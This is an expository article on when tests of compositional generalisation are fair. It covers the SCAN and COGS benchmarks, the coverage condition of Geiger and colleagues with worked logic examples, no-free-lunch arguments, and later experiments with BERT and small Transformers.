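# Fair evaluation when training data does not support the generalisation being tested

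## What makes a test of generalisation unfair?

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on inputs that were not in its training data. To measure it, researchers divide examples into a training set and a test set. The model learns from the inputs and correct answers in the training set, and the researchers then score it on the test set. They usually divide the examples at random, so both sets come from the same distribution and differ only by chance. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) describes this procedure, called in-distribution testing, as theoretically grounded and still relevant for certifying systems.

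A model can pass an in-distribution test without having learned the rule behind the answers, because every test item closely resembles something in the training set. To check whether a model has learned the rule, researchers use held-out cases, which test it on a word, structure or combination that they kept out of the training set. Many held-out cases test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a person who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice", and researchers want to know whether a model does too.

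A model can score low on a held-out case because it learns poorly, or because the training data lacks the information that determines the right answer, in which case even a perfect learner could fail. A better model fixes only the first problem. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) call the second "a data limitation that no model could overcome", and call an evaluation fair only if the training data suffices for the generalisation it demands. They judge two published tests unfair by this standard. A 2013 test by Samuel Bowman held out entire patterns of reasoning, and a 2018 test by Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema required models to recognise De Morgan's laws, a basic set of logical equivalences, with no example of them in training.

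### "Jump" and the SCAN commands

It can be hard to tell which cause is responsible, as SCAN, a small artificial task, shows. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 English words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence, drawn from 6 actions. For example, the correct output for "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, which means turning left twice to face backwards, jumping once and walking three steps.

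Lake and Baroni first split the commands at random, with 80% for training. Their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. Every test command was new, but, as *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) points out, nothing systematic separated the two sets. They then held out "jump". The training set contained the single-word command "jump", along with all the commands for walking, running and looking, and the test consisted of longer commands such as "jump twice". The best score fell to 1.2%. (These were small recurrent networks that learned from SCAN alone, and their scores say nothing about current systems.)

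The failure could lie with the networks or with the training data. Lake and Baroni argue that the data contained enough evidence, because it illustrated "twice", "around" and the other modifiers with many verbs. A system that had extracted the rule "X twice means X and X" would only need to replace X with "jump". Yet they grant that the set-up is arguably "too opaque for a computational model", which could lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) say more bluntly, in *Jump to better conclusions*, that nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is a verb.

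Both teams tried adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. Lake and Baroni's network still scored only 38.3% with eight of them and 88.4% with thirty-two, and they concluded that the lack of evidence was not the whole explanation. One of the networks that Bastings and colleagues trained went from 12.5% with no added commands to 58.2% with one and 99.6% with thirty-two. Such a large gain from one example suggests that missing evidence accounted for a good part of the original failure. The slower improvement in Lake and Baroni's network suggests that it was also a weak learner, so a low score can reflect both causes.

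In the original data, "walk", "run" and "look" each stand for one action when they occur alone, and each accepts the same modifiers. "Jump" also stands for one action when it occurs alone, but the data doesn't show whether it accepts those modifiers. A learner can work out "jump twice" only if it assumes that words with the same kind of meaning also accept the same modifiers, or makes another assumption that leads to the same result.

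### When the data fits two rules

*Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) explains the problem with a cleaner example, taken from English adjectives. Most adjectives can come either after a verb ("the cat is sleepy") or before a noun ("the sleepy cat"), but "asleep" can come only after a verb, so "the asleep cat" is wrong. Suppose a training set contains some adjective only in sentences of the form "the cat is ...", and the test concerns its use before a noun. The data fits a rule that treats the adjective like "sleepy" and fits equally well a rule that treats it like "asleep". The two rules give opposite answers on the test, so the data doesn't determine which rule is right.

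Adding more sentences of the same kind does not show whether the adjective can precede a noun. A learner could treat the absence of that use from a thousand examples as evidence against it only if the examples were a representative sample of English, and they are not representative if a researcher has removed every use before a noun.

If two rules agree on everything in the training set, a learner receives the same input whichever rule is true. It therefore gives the same output, which must be wrong for at least one of them. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument to show how much depends on the split between training and test. It considers tasks with two labels, infinitely many possible inputs and at least three candidate rules. It proves that, for any size of training set, the training inputs can be chosen so that every learner fails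 to identify at least one of the candidates. Even a training source with infinitely many possible inputs can omit the inputs on which the rules differ, which are the ones that matter if the test measures that difference.

### Why a learner always needs a bias

No learner, however good, can generalise from data alone without making assumptions. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show why by simple counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a function *f* assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. The training data gives *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11, and the learner must predict *f*(0).

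The outputs for sixteen inputs are still undetermined, and each has nineteen possible values, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value of *f*(0). The same holds for any finite problem. With *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observations, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and they divide equally among the *k* answers at any input outside the training set.

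Most people would still answer 0, because *f*(*x*) = *x* fits all three facts. So does *f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), if one keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the function agrees with the data, but it gives *f*(0) = 9. Which rule a learner picks depends on its bias, meaning its built-in or acquired preferences among the rules that fit. A learner that considers only rules of the form *ax* + *b* needs just two of the three facts to arrive at *f*(*x*) = *x* and the answer 0. A learner that considers only rules of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b* has the same number of candidates, 361, and arrives at 9 with equal certainty. The three data points don't favour either family, although the second looks contrived.

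Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems, and Ebtekar and colleagues trace the idea back to David Hume's problem of induction. In the best-known version, which *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) credits to Wolpert and Schaffer, every learner averages 50% on unseen examples across all possible problems with two answers. Learning from earlier problems which rules tend to be true does not by itself avoid this limit. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that guessing the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it.

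No training set by itself supports a held-out case. A test is supported if its right answers follow from the training data together with stated assumptions about the learner, and unsupported otherwise. Much of the disagreement about fairness is over which assumptions a test may rely on.

### COGS, and two kinds of generalisation

SCAN commands are far from ordinary language. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) comes closer by using a fragment of English. The model must turn each sentence into a logical form, a formal notation for its meaning. For "A cat smiled", the correct output is cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁). Here x₁ stands for the cat, x₂ stands for the event of smiling, and smile.agent(x₂, x₁) means that the cat is the one who smiles.

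In 2020, Kim and Linzen trained networks on 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. They tested the networks on 3,000 in-distribution sentences and on 21,000 sentences covering 21 kinds of case held out of training. The networks got 96–99% of the in-distribution sentences right and 16–35% of the held-out cases.

The held-out cases divide into two groups. In one, training includes "A hedgehog ate the cake" and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Training never shows "hedgehog" as an object, but it shows plenty of other nouns in that position. Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalisation, the use of a known word in a position where training showed only similar words. In the other group, training includes "Noah ate the cake on the plate" and the test includes "The cake on the table burned". No training sentence has any phrase like "on the table" attached to its subject. This is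 structural generalisation, the use of a known phrase structure in a position where training never showed it. Three of the 21 cases are structural, and the 2020 networks scored at or near zero on all three. A small network that Jabbar and colleagues trained five years later got none of the "cake on the table" sentences right, against 98% on a lexical case with proper names. Researchers dispute whether the training sentences support structural generalisation.

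*Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) shows the same contrast on SCAN. In one experiment, the training data left out every command containing "jump around right" but included "walk around right", "run around right" and all other uses of "jump". The network got 98.43% of the missing commands right. In another, the training data left out "around right" for every verb but included "around left" and plain "right", and accuracy fell to 2.46%.

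Whether a test is lexical or structural does not settle whether the training data support it. Lake and Baroni's original "jump" test is lexical by this definition, and networks failed it almost completely. Those networks had been trained on "jump" only in isolation, whereas Loula and colleagues' network had been trained on it in many other commands. Loula and colleagues therefore regard the original test as more a matter of learning a new word quickly than of composition. They also ran a version with "opposite right" removed from the training data for every verb. This gap has the same form as the one for "around right", yet the network scored 47.62%, compared with 2.46% for "around right". The main difference is that "around" requires four repetitions of a turn and an action, while "opposite" requires two turns and one action. Missing support is therefore a poor explanation for the difference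 in scores, and Loula and colleagues suspect a limit in the network's memory.

### What this kind of unfairness is not

A test of generalisation is unfair in the sense used here when the training data gives the learner no means of arriving at the answer key, even though the key may be correct. This differs from the usual meaning in public debate about AI, where an unfair system is one that treats some social group worse than another. A test can lack support without involving people at all, as the example of the numbers from 0 to 18 shows. Mislabelled test items are a different fault again, because the answer key is wrong and a model that has learned the right rule loses marks for following it.

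Data contamination, where test items appear in the training data, can inflate scores by letting a model answer from memory. Outsiders often cannot check large language models for contamination because the contents of the training sets are largely unknown (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*).

Pruthi and colleagues also found that a test can be too easy even when no answers have leaked in the usual sense. They trained models to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or returning the most frequent letter. Different sequences sometimes compute the same function, so a test sequence can be absent from training even though an equivalent one was included. When the researchers kept equivalent sequences from appearing in both the training and test sets, the scores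 of models trained only on final outputs fell to near zero.

### Three ways to design around the problem

The most direct way to avoid an unfair test is for its designer to show that the training data was sufficient before blaming a model for a failure. Geiger and colleagues do this with a formal criterion that requires a simple lookup-table learner to be able to solve the task perfectly.

A designer can also keep both supported and unsupported cases and choose how often to sample each, which has a large effect on any overall score. Kim and Linzen gave each of their 21 cases 1,000 sentences, so structural cases make up one seventh of the total. A model that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score about 86%. If half of the sentences were structural, the same model would score 50%.

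The remaining option is to define the test distribution, meaning which items can occur and how often, before running any model. This prevents designers from adjusting the test once they know which items are hard for models, but it does not by itself guarantee that the data supports the answers. Jabbar and colleagues similarly propose that designers set out in advance how a learner could get from the training data to the solution. If there is no way to do so, or if different ways lead to different answers, they do not consider the task well-posed, because the training data does not determine a single learning target.

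## When can training data be proved sufficient?

A designer can prove that training data supports a test by describing one learner, simple enough to analyse on paper, that gets every test item right after training on that data. Geiger and colleagues built their 2019 account of fairness on this idea. Their baseline learner only memorises, and its one bias is that it is given in advance the way each problem breaks down into smaller ones. They argue that if this learner can solve a test, a shortage of data cannot explain why a more sophisticated model fails it. The proof is sound for the baseline learner, but it is much less clear whether it carries over to other models.

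### Composition trees and the baseline learner

Computing (2 + 3) × 4 takes an addition and then a multiplication, and these steps form a tree. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 are its leaves. The addition is a node above 2 and 3, and the multiplication is the top node, or root, above the addition and the 4. The multiplication receives only 5 and 4, so its result is the same whether the 5 came from 2 + 3 or from 1 + 4. A learner that has seen 5 × 4 in one problem can therefore reuse the result in another.

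Geiger and colleagues define a composition tree as a combination of three things:

- an ordered tree, which fixes the leaves, the nodes above them and the connections between them;
- a domain for every node, meaning the set of values that can occur there;
- a function for every node above the leaves, which takes one value from each node directly below it (its children) and returns a value in the node's own domain.

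One writes the input on the leaves and applies the functions from bottom to top. The value at the root is the output.

The baseline learner starts with the bare tree and has to fill in the domains and functions from examples. Each training example comes with a correct label for every node. For the sum above, the labels would include the intermediate result 5 as well as the final answer 20. The learner follows these steps:

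1. Give every node an empty set of values, and give every node above the leaves an empty lookup table.
2. Take a training example and start at the root. Add the root's label to its set of values, and write a row in its table that pairs the labels of its children with its own label.
3. Do the same for each child, and for the children's children, down to the leaves. At a leaf, just add the input symbol to the set of values.
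4. Repeat this for every training example.

To answer a new question, the learner looks up the value at each node, again from bottom to top. If a table has no row for the values from below, the learner cannot fill the gap and so has no answer.

Geiger and colleagues call a training set fair for a task if the baseline learner learns the task perfectly from it. They then give a condition, here called coverage, that guarantees fairness: for every function in the tree and every combination of values it can receive, at least one training example presents that combination to that function.

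We can show that coverage is enough by working up from the leaves. The leaf values are correct because they are the input. When a node's children have correct values, coverage guarantees that some training example included that combination as input to the node's function. The table therefore has a row for it, and the row is correct because the training labels are correct. So the node's own value is correct too, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the root.

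### A worked example from logic

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with eight sentences of propositional logic. Each is a truth value (T for true or F for false) followed by the arrow ⇒, one of two operators, and another truth value. The arrow means "if ... then" and gives F only when the left side is T and the right side is F. The operator ¬ means "not", and ε leaves the value after it unchanged.

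The tree has two functions. The lower one applies ¬ or ε to the truth value on the right. The upper one applies ⇒ to the truth value on the left and the result from below. Four of the eight sentences make up the training set:

| Training sentence | Lower function | Upper function |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F = F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T = T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F = T |
| F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T = T |

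Each function can receive four combinations of inputs, and each training sentence supplies one row of each function's table. The four training sentences therefore fill both tables, and no smaller training set could. The remaining four sentences, T ⇒ ¬T, T ⇒ εT, F ⇒ ¬F and F ⇒ εF, are a fair test. For T ⇒ ¬T, the learner finds ¬T = F from the third training sentence and T ⇒ F = F from the first, so it answers F.

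Now delete F ⇒ ¬T from the training set. The other three sentences never show what ¬T is, and they never show what F ⇒ F is. Each could be T or F, so four composition trees fit the remaining data:

| Value of ¬T | Value of F ⇒ F | Answer to T ⇒ ¬T | Answer to F ⇒ εF |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | T | F | T |
| F | F | F | F |
| T | T | T | T |
| T | F | T | F |

The first row matches ordinary logic, but nothing in the data favours it. The data no longer determine the answers to two of the four test items. They still determine the answers to the other two, T ⇒ εT and F ⇒ ¬F, because every row needed for those remains. An ideal learner that guessed the undetermined items at random would average three out of four, and a researcher who had not noticed the gap in the data might mistake that score for a flaw in the learner.

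The labels for intermediate steps matter as much as the choice of sentences. Suppose F ⇒ ¬T is restored to the training set, but the only label for each sentence is its final truth value. The learner is still given the shape of the tree and the fact that the lower function has two possible values. Twelve composition trees now fit the four training sentences. They form six pairs, because swapping the names of the two intermediate values does not change any sentence's truth value. For each of the four test items, some pairs give T and others give F, so the training data determines none of the answers.

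In one quite natural wrong tree, ¬ gives "true" and ε gives "false", whatever comes after them. This tree gives the right final answer for all four training sentences but the wrong one for T ⇒ ¬T and T ⇒ εT. A single intermediate label, εT = T, rules it out.

Fairness also depends on which tree the designer assumes. Suppose a single function takes the whole sentence at once. Its table has eight rows, one for each sentence, and the training set fills only four of them. The same split is then unfair, as is any other split that holds out a sentence. As Geiger and colleagues note, the two-level tree needs fewer training sentences because ⇒ receives only a truth value and not the phrase that produced it.

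### Why two earlier tests count as unfair

The condition is mainly used in natural language inference, the task of deciding how the truth of one sentence bears on the truth of another. For example, "every animal eats" entails "some dog eats", since dogs are animals. A tree that processes both sentences together can compute such relations. At the bottom, it compares "animal" with "dog" and determines that the first is broader. Higher up, the pair of quantifiers "every" and "some" acts as a function that turns "broader" into "entails". If "some" comes first and "every" second, the function turns "broader" into the reverse relation, in which the second sentence entails the first.

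Coverage requires training data that presents every such function with every relation it can receive. Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, held some of these combinations out of training. One design held out every example of a particular reasoning pattern, such as comparing "most" with "no" when the rest of the sentence is the same. A stricter design held out every example with those two quantifiers on opposite sides of the comparison. The baseline learner would lack one row of its table in the first design and the whole table in the second, so Geiger and colleagues call both designs unfair.

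In the other test, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained a network that correctly labelled 98.9–99.5% of randomly held-out sentence pairs. They then gave it 160 pairs such as "all hippos bark" and "no hippos not bark", which are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, and it recognised the equivalence no more often than chance. They concluded that the network had learned many local patterns but no general notion of equivalence. Their paper appeared in *Proceedings of the Conference on Logic and Machine Learning in Natural Language*, edited by Dobnik and Lappin (2017), though Geiger and colleagues cite it as a 2018 paper.

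Veldhoen and Zuidema's training data contained no pairs of equivalent sentences except identical ones, because the system that labelled the data could not derive De Morgan's laws. Geiger and colleagues point out that the held-out pairs were the only examples in which the functions for "all" with "no", and for "not all" with "some", received certain relations as input. The baseline learner would fail on them too, so the network's low score on these pairs is poor evidence that it learned less than the data offered. Veldhoen and Zuidema also examined the network's internal representations and found no unified pattern for equivalence. The missing data undermines that part of their case less directly.

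Bowman's results are harder to reconcile with the definition. His network scored 93.6% on its target set of "most" and "no" sentences under the stricter design, which removed every example of that pairing from the training data. Bowman explains that "most dogs bark" entails "some dogs bark", which is the negation of "no dogs bark", so the first and last sentences cannot both be true. The training data still contained both of these relations, so a learner can work out the answer if it assumes that relations can be combined in this way. The baseline learner makes no such assumption and cannot combine two examples to fill a missing row.

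Chaining does not reach the correct answer for "some" and "no". According to Bowman, with that pairing removed, the logic supports only the weaker conclusion that the two sentences cannot both be true, not the correct one that exactly one of them must be. The network scored 0% on this target set, and 84% of its answers were the weaker conclusion. The coverage condition therefore puts two tests in the same class even though the data supports an answer to only one of them, given an assumption about chaining that many people would find reasonable.

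These scores need some caution because they come from a few small target sets. The network also scored 0% on "some" and "no" in an easier design whose training data still showed the same pattern with other words, so weak learning was part of the problem. On "two" and "all", it scored 0% in that easier design and 100% in a harder one, a difference that support alone cannot explain.

### The 2019 language inference experiment

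Geiger and colleagues wanted a test that was very hard and provably fair. The model must label each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Every sentence follows one template, with a quantifier, adjective and noun on each side of a verb, plus an optional negation and adverb. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and each of the other word classes has 100 words. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock".

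The researchers deliberately made the vocabulary trivial. Two different nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in matching positions are always unrelated, so all the difficulty comes from how quantifiers, negation and modifiers interact. The task's tree covers more than 10²⁶ sentence pairs.

An algorithm with adjustable difficulty generates the data and guarantees coverage. At the easiest setting, training can draw on every possible pair. At the hardest, the data contains only what coverage requires, because the algorithm restricts how each intermediate value can arise, depending on the values beside it. The logic example works the same way. Its two truth values always differ in the training sentences (T ⇒ εF, F ⇒ ¬T) and always match in the test sentences (T ⇒ ¬T, F ⇒ εF), so a learner that relies on surface patterns does badly.

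The main experiment used 500,000 training pairs sampled at the hardest setting and 10,000 test pairs sampled from those that the setting excluded from training. The three labels were balanced, so random guessing would score about 33%. The baseline learner found a perfect solution when run on the data.

Each neural network had to predict the relation between the two full sentences and also between 11 pairs of smaller phrases within them, such as "happily kicks" and "kicks". This gave the networks the same intermediate labels as the baseline learner, apart from a few nodes where the label would add nothing. The researchers trained six architectures five times each and reported the average accuracy:

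| Model | How it processes the two sentences | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | Averages the word representations in each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| TreeNN | Combines words along each sentence's own tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM encoder | Processes each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Attention LSTM | Works word by word and can link words across the sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
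| CompTreeNN | Combines both sentences along one shared tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | Uses the same shared tree with a different combining function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The first four are standard designs of the time. The LSTM encoder learned the training set almost perfectly and still got nearly half the test wrong. Results varied between runs, especially for the TreeNN, which reached 65.8% in one run. Larger networks made almost the same errors, so Geiger and colleagues concluded that the problem was the architecture. Three of the standard models compress each sentence separately before comparing them, so they can do little of the step-by-step comparison that the task needs. The fourth can match words across the sentences but cannot repeat the matching at each level up a tree.

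The result can also be described as a difference in built-in bias. The two models that did well had the shared tree built in, as does the baseline learner, while the four standard models had to discover it. The proof of fairness applies to learners that start with the tree, so it doesn't establish that 500,000 examples are enough for a learner that must also discover it. The standard models' failure shows that they lacked a useful bias, but not that they failed to use information that was sufficient for a learner without that bias.

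Without intermediate labels, all six models failed at the hardest setting, as one would expect if the labels are part of what makes the test fair. But of the four standard models, only CBoW did significantly better at that setting with the labels than without them.

As the researchers made the task easier by repeating the necessary information in more ways in the training data, the two shared-tree models quickly reached perfect scores. The standard models hardly improved until the task was almost pure memorisation, and CBoW never solved it because it ignores word order. At the easiest setting, the shared-tree models scored perfectly even without intermediate labels. Enough repetition can evidently make up for missing labels, though at that point the task requires little generalisation.

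### Later runs with Transformers

None of the six models was a Transformer, the architecture behind current large language models. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT, a Transformer pretrained on ordinary English text, on the hardest fair version of the task. After training on the task, BERT scored 88.5% on the test without a built-in tree, compared with 46.3% for a bidirectional LSTM without pretraining.

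BERT's test accuracy of 88.5% weakens the 2019 suggestion that a model needs a special structure to succeed. But that accuracy depended heavily on the intermediate labels. When Geiger and colleagues removed the labelled phrases from the 2021 training data, it fell to 54.5%, about the level of the standard models in 2019, so BERT's pretraining on English did not make up for the missing labels.

BERT's pretraining complicates the comparison between the 2019 and 2021 experiments. The 2019 experiment used artificial tokens in place of English words, so that models could learn only from the training set. The 2021 version used real words, and the researchers split "not every" and "does not" into separate words so that BERT could use what it had learned about them. We therefore can't tell from the 2021 result whether a Transformer without pretraining would pass.

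Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* that BERT could have represented a perfect solution. They chose one intermediate step of the tree, the relation between the two verb phrases with their objects, and assigned it a place inside the network. During training, they ran BERT on two examples, copied the internal state at that place from one run into the other, and trained BERT to give the answer that the tree gives when the corresponding intermediate value is swapped. With this method, accuracy reached about 100%.

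So BERT had enough capacity, and the errors in the earlier run came from how it had learned. But the new method used the tree to compute answers for the swapped states, which is information that the original examples do not contain. A simpler method, in which the researchers swapped phrases between training examples and used the tree to label the results, also gave perfect accuracy. Geiger and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the extra examples remove the need to generalise. Neither success shows that a model can solve the task from the fair training set alone. (BERT is also very small by current standards, so none of these scores indicates what the best models of 2026 would do.)

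### Is coverage sufficient or necessary?

In the formal definition in their 2019 paper, Geiger and colleagues describe coverage as a property "sufficient for fairness", but a few lines later they write that some published tests fail to meet "this minimal requirement", which treats coverage as necessary. If coverage is sufficient, a training set that has it is fair, but one that lacks it may be fair too. A lack of coverage makes a test unfair only if coverage is also necessary, and the paper's verdicts on Bowman and on Veldhoen and Zuidema rely on its being necessary.

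Coverage is both sufficient and necessary for the baseline learner to succeed. It is necessary because if a row is missing and its values can occur together, some input needs that row and the learner has no answer for it. This is why Geiger and colleagues can say that a dataset for the logic example is fair "if and only if" it covers every input of ⇒, ¬ and ε. The verdicts on the earlier tests are therefore correct for the baseline learner. But an unfair test was supposed to be one that no model could pass, and the failure of the baseline learner, which is a lookup table, doesn't show that every other model would fail.

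Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out the confusion between the two claims. They accept that coverage is sufficient but argue that it is too strict to be necessary, because if it were, we could never expect a model to use a known phrase structure in a new position. People do this easily. In their example, the subject of a sentence is a long clause about a hedgehog that ate almost a whole cake and went to sleep in its burrow. Almost every reader understands the sentence, though hardly any have seen that exact structure as a subject.

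The comparison with people is limited evidence, because an adult reader has met a great many complicated subjects over the years, while a network in these experiments learns from a small artificial dataset. People's success shows that some learners, with some experience, do not need coverage, but not that the small dataset points to the right answer. The experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. Moisio and colleagues trained networks from scratch, and just adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training sentences was enough for the networks to get most of a COGS test right, even though that test violates the condition.

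A high score doesn't prove that the data determined the answer, as a defender of the strict view could point out. A rule that bars the held-out structure from the new position would still fit the training set, and the network may have had a bias that matched the answer key. The same is true of fair tests, where the baseline learner succeeds only because its bias, the assumed tree, matches the key. The two cases differ in which assumption one has to accept.

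The coverage requirement is strictest when different inputs never produce the same intermediate value. The value at each node then identifies everything below it, so every possible input needs its own row at the root, and a fair training set has to contain them all. SCAN comes close to this case. When Loula and colleagues held out only "jump around right", a lookup table that combined verb, modifier and direction would have had no row for it. Their network still got almost all of the held-out commands right, so a definition that calls this test unfair reflects the limits of lookup tables.

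In an earlier experiment, reported in another paper from Dobnik and Lappin's volume, Avcu, Shibata and Heinz trained networks to tell which strings of symbols follow a hidden pattern. To check the quality of their data, they ran RPNI, an algorithm that provably learns any pattern of a certain broad class if it has enough examples. On the most complex of the three long-distance patterns, RPNI scored 81.7% on the first of two test sets after 1,000 training strings, 87.3% after 10,000 and 100% after 100,000. If RPNI is the baseline for sufficiency, the two smaller training sets were insufficient. But all six networks beat RPNI with both of those sets, scoring 85.7–90.3% after 1,000 strings and 90.8–99.1% after 10,000.

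Avcu and colleagues also saw that the check could mislead in the other direction. RPNI can learn only patterns that a machine with fixed memory can recognise. Some networks can learn patterns outside that class and may need additional data to rule them out, so training data that is sufficient for RPNI may be insufficient for those networks. Avcu and colleagues call the check "suggestive but not probative". The same holds for composition trees, where a model that can represent many more solutions than the baseline learner has more wrong ones to exclude.

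Researchers have proved other sufficient conditions from other assumptions. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, derive conditions on the range of the training data and on the model's architecture that do not require the data to contain every combination. According to *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), their theorem requires that, when one factor at a time is held fixed, the training data varies enough in the others for the model to identify each component. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* relates this condition and two similar ones to its own notion of module coverage. Such conditions are well suited to measuring support by degree.

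For models that generate images from descriptions, *Learning by Analogy* (2025) claims a condition that is both sufficient and necessary. Under its assumptions, a model can depict a peacock eating rice "if and only if" it has already learned the relevant component from another example, such as a chicken eating rice. This resembles coverage, since some training example has to show how eating rice works, but that example can show a chicken instead of a peacock. The "only if" holds only for data generated as the theorem assumes.

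These results make it unlikely that any single condition on training data will be necessary for every learner. Each proof shows that the data suffices for a learner that makes certain assumptions. A designer who relies on such a proof has to state those assumptions and argue that the model under test should share them. The proof for coverage assumes a known tree and correct labels for the intermediate steps.

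The second assumption is harder to meet outside artificial tasks, because most real data includes only final answers. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studies a case where the intermediate structure is hidden. Generalisation then depends on whether training can recover something that behaves like the hidden components, apart from differences that do not matter. In the logic example with only final truth values, the names of the two intermediate values could be swapped without affecting the answers. Treating trees that differed only in this way as the same reduced the twelve trees to six, but those six still gave conflicting answers for every test item.

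## Is it fair to test a known structure in a new position?

One of the 21 COGS tests has produced four competing explanations of why models fail it. It is the structural test with sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where a prepositional phrase modifies the subject although such phrases modify only objects in training. Networks trained from scratch, which here means on COGS alone, score about 0% on this subject-phrase test, yet they can score above 90% on a lexical test with proper names. The four explanations blame the training data, the way COGS writes its logical forms, the architecture of the networks, and a lack of variety among the training phrases. (COGS has two other structural tests, which involve deeper nesting. Moisio and colleagues set them aside because the correct answers contain variable names that never occur in training.)

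Kim and Linzen chose this gap to find out which rule a model learns. A general rule lets a prepositional phrase modify any noun phrase, while a restricted rule allows it only in objects. They want models to learn the general rule, as children apparently do without hearing modifiers in every position. They concede that the test may be harder than the problem children face. In a sample of speech to children, they counted 13 prepositional phrases on subjects and more than 100 on objects, whereas the COGS training set has none on subjects.

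A learner could fit the training sentences with at least one other rule, which treats the noun just before the verb as its subject. This works for "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but in "The cake on the table burned" it picks the table instead of the cake. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) found that such mistakes contribute to a small Transformer's high error rate on this test. The training sentences therefore don't determine the intended rule without some assumption about the learner that excludes the others.

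### The case for calling the test unfair

Jabbar and colleagues argue that the training data is at fault. Their small Transformer, trained from scratch on COGS, scored 0% on the subject-phrase test and 98% on the proper-name test. The same kind of network scored 1% and 92% when trained on ReCOGS (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023), a revised version of COGS. It got at least 95% of the in-distribution sentences right on both versions.

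In the proper-name test, the name "Paula" occurs in training only as a single word with its logical form. The model must then interpret sentences in which Paula is the subject or the object. Jabbar and colleagues argue that this takes just one new inference. The logical form of "Paula" has the same shape as those of the other names, so the model can group them together, and the other names occur in both positions. Prepositional phrases offer no such route, because none of them ever occurs in a subject. To test this account, the researchers broke the route for names in different places, using ReCOGS:

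| Training data | Paula as subject | Paula as object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 81% |
| Paula's logical form altered | 3% | 19% |
| No names as subjects | 22% | 40% |
| No names as objects | 85% | 62% |

The altered logical form looked like that of an intransitive verb. Jabbar and colleagues take the fall from 92% to 3% as strong evidence that the model uses the logical form to group Paula with the other names. But the change both removes a clue and suggests that "Paula" is a verb. The result therefore shows how heavily the model relies on the logical form, but not how well it would do with no clue at all.

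Jabbar and colleagues removed every name from subject position in the training data, which gave the easy test the same kind of gap as the test of prepositional phrases in subjects. Accuracy on subjects fell to 22%, which they read as evidence that the missing position also causes the failure on prepositional phrases. Because the removal made the training set smaller, they trained for twice as long. In a control without names as objects, accuracy on subjects stayed at 85%, so the drop was not simply the result of losing some of the data.

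The control also counts against their conclusion. Its training data lacked an entire position too, since no name appeared as an object, but the model still got 62% of the object sentences right. When the researchers removed names from subject position, accuracy on objects fell from 81% to 40%, even though names still appeared as objects. Jabbar and colleagues say they cannot explain why subjects matter more. A missing position lowers accuracy, but these scores do not show that it makes the right answer impossible to learn.

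In another experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on the ReCOGS sentences without their logical forms. They then hid the preposition in 100 sentences like "Emma ate the cake on the table" and 100 like "The cake on the table burned". They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, for the preposition to which the model gave the highest probability. Surprisal averaged 0.89 after objects and 5.35 after subjects. A preposition was therefore typically about 22 times less probable after a subject than after an object if the logarithms are to base 2, or about 86 times if they are natural logarithms.

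Jabbar and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty is syntactic and arises before the model gets to the meaning. That is plausible, but any model that had learned the training sentences well would give a similar result, since prepositions hardly ever follow the first noun in those sentences. The surprisal scores confirm that the model learned this pattern, but they don't show whether a learner could still work out what the test sentences mean.

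The most direct experiment added prepositional phrases with "beside" to some training subjects, while phrases with "in" and "on" still occurred only in objects. Accuracy rose from 4% to 87%, which shows that direct evidence is enough, but not that it is necessary. As with names, the model could now group "in" and "on" with "beside" and learn from "beside" where such phrases can go. Jabbar and colleagues argue that if this evidence makes so much difference, withholding it is "manifestly unfair". Moisio and colleagues reply that the added sentences turn the structural test into a lexical one, because the model has now seen the structure in a subject and only has to extend it to two more words.

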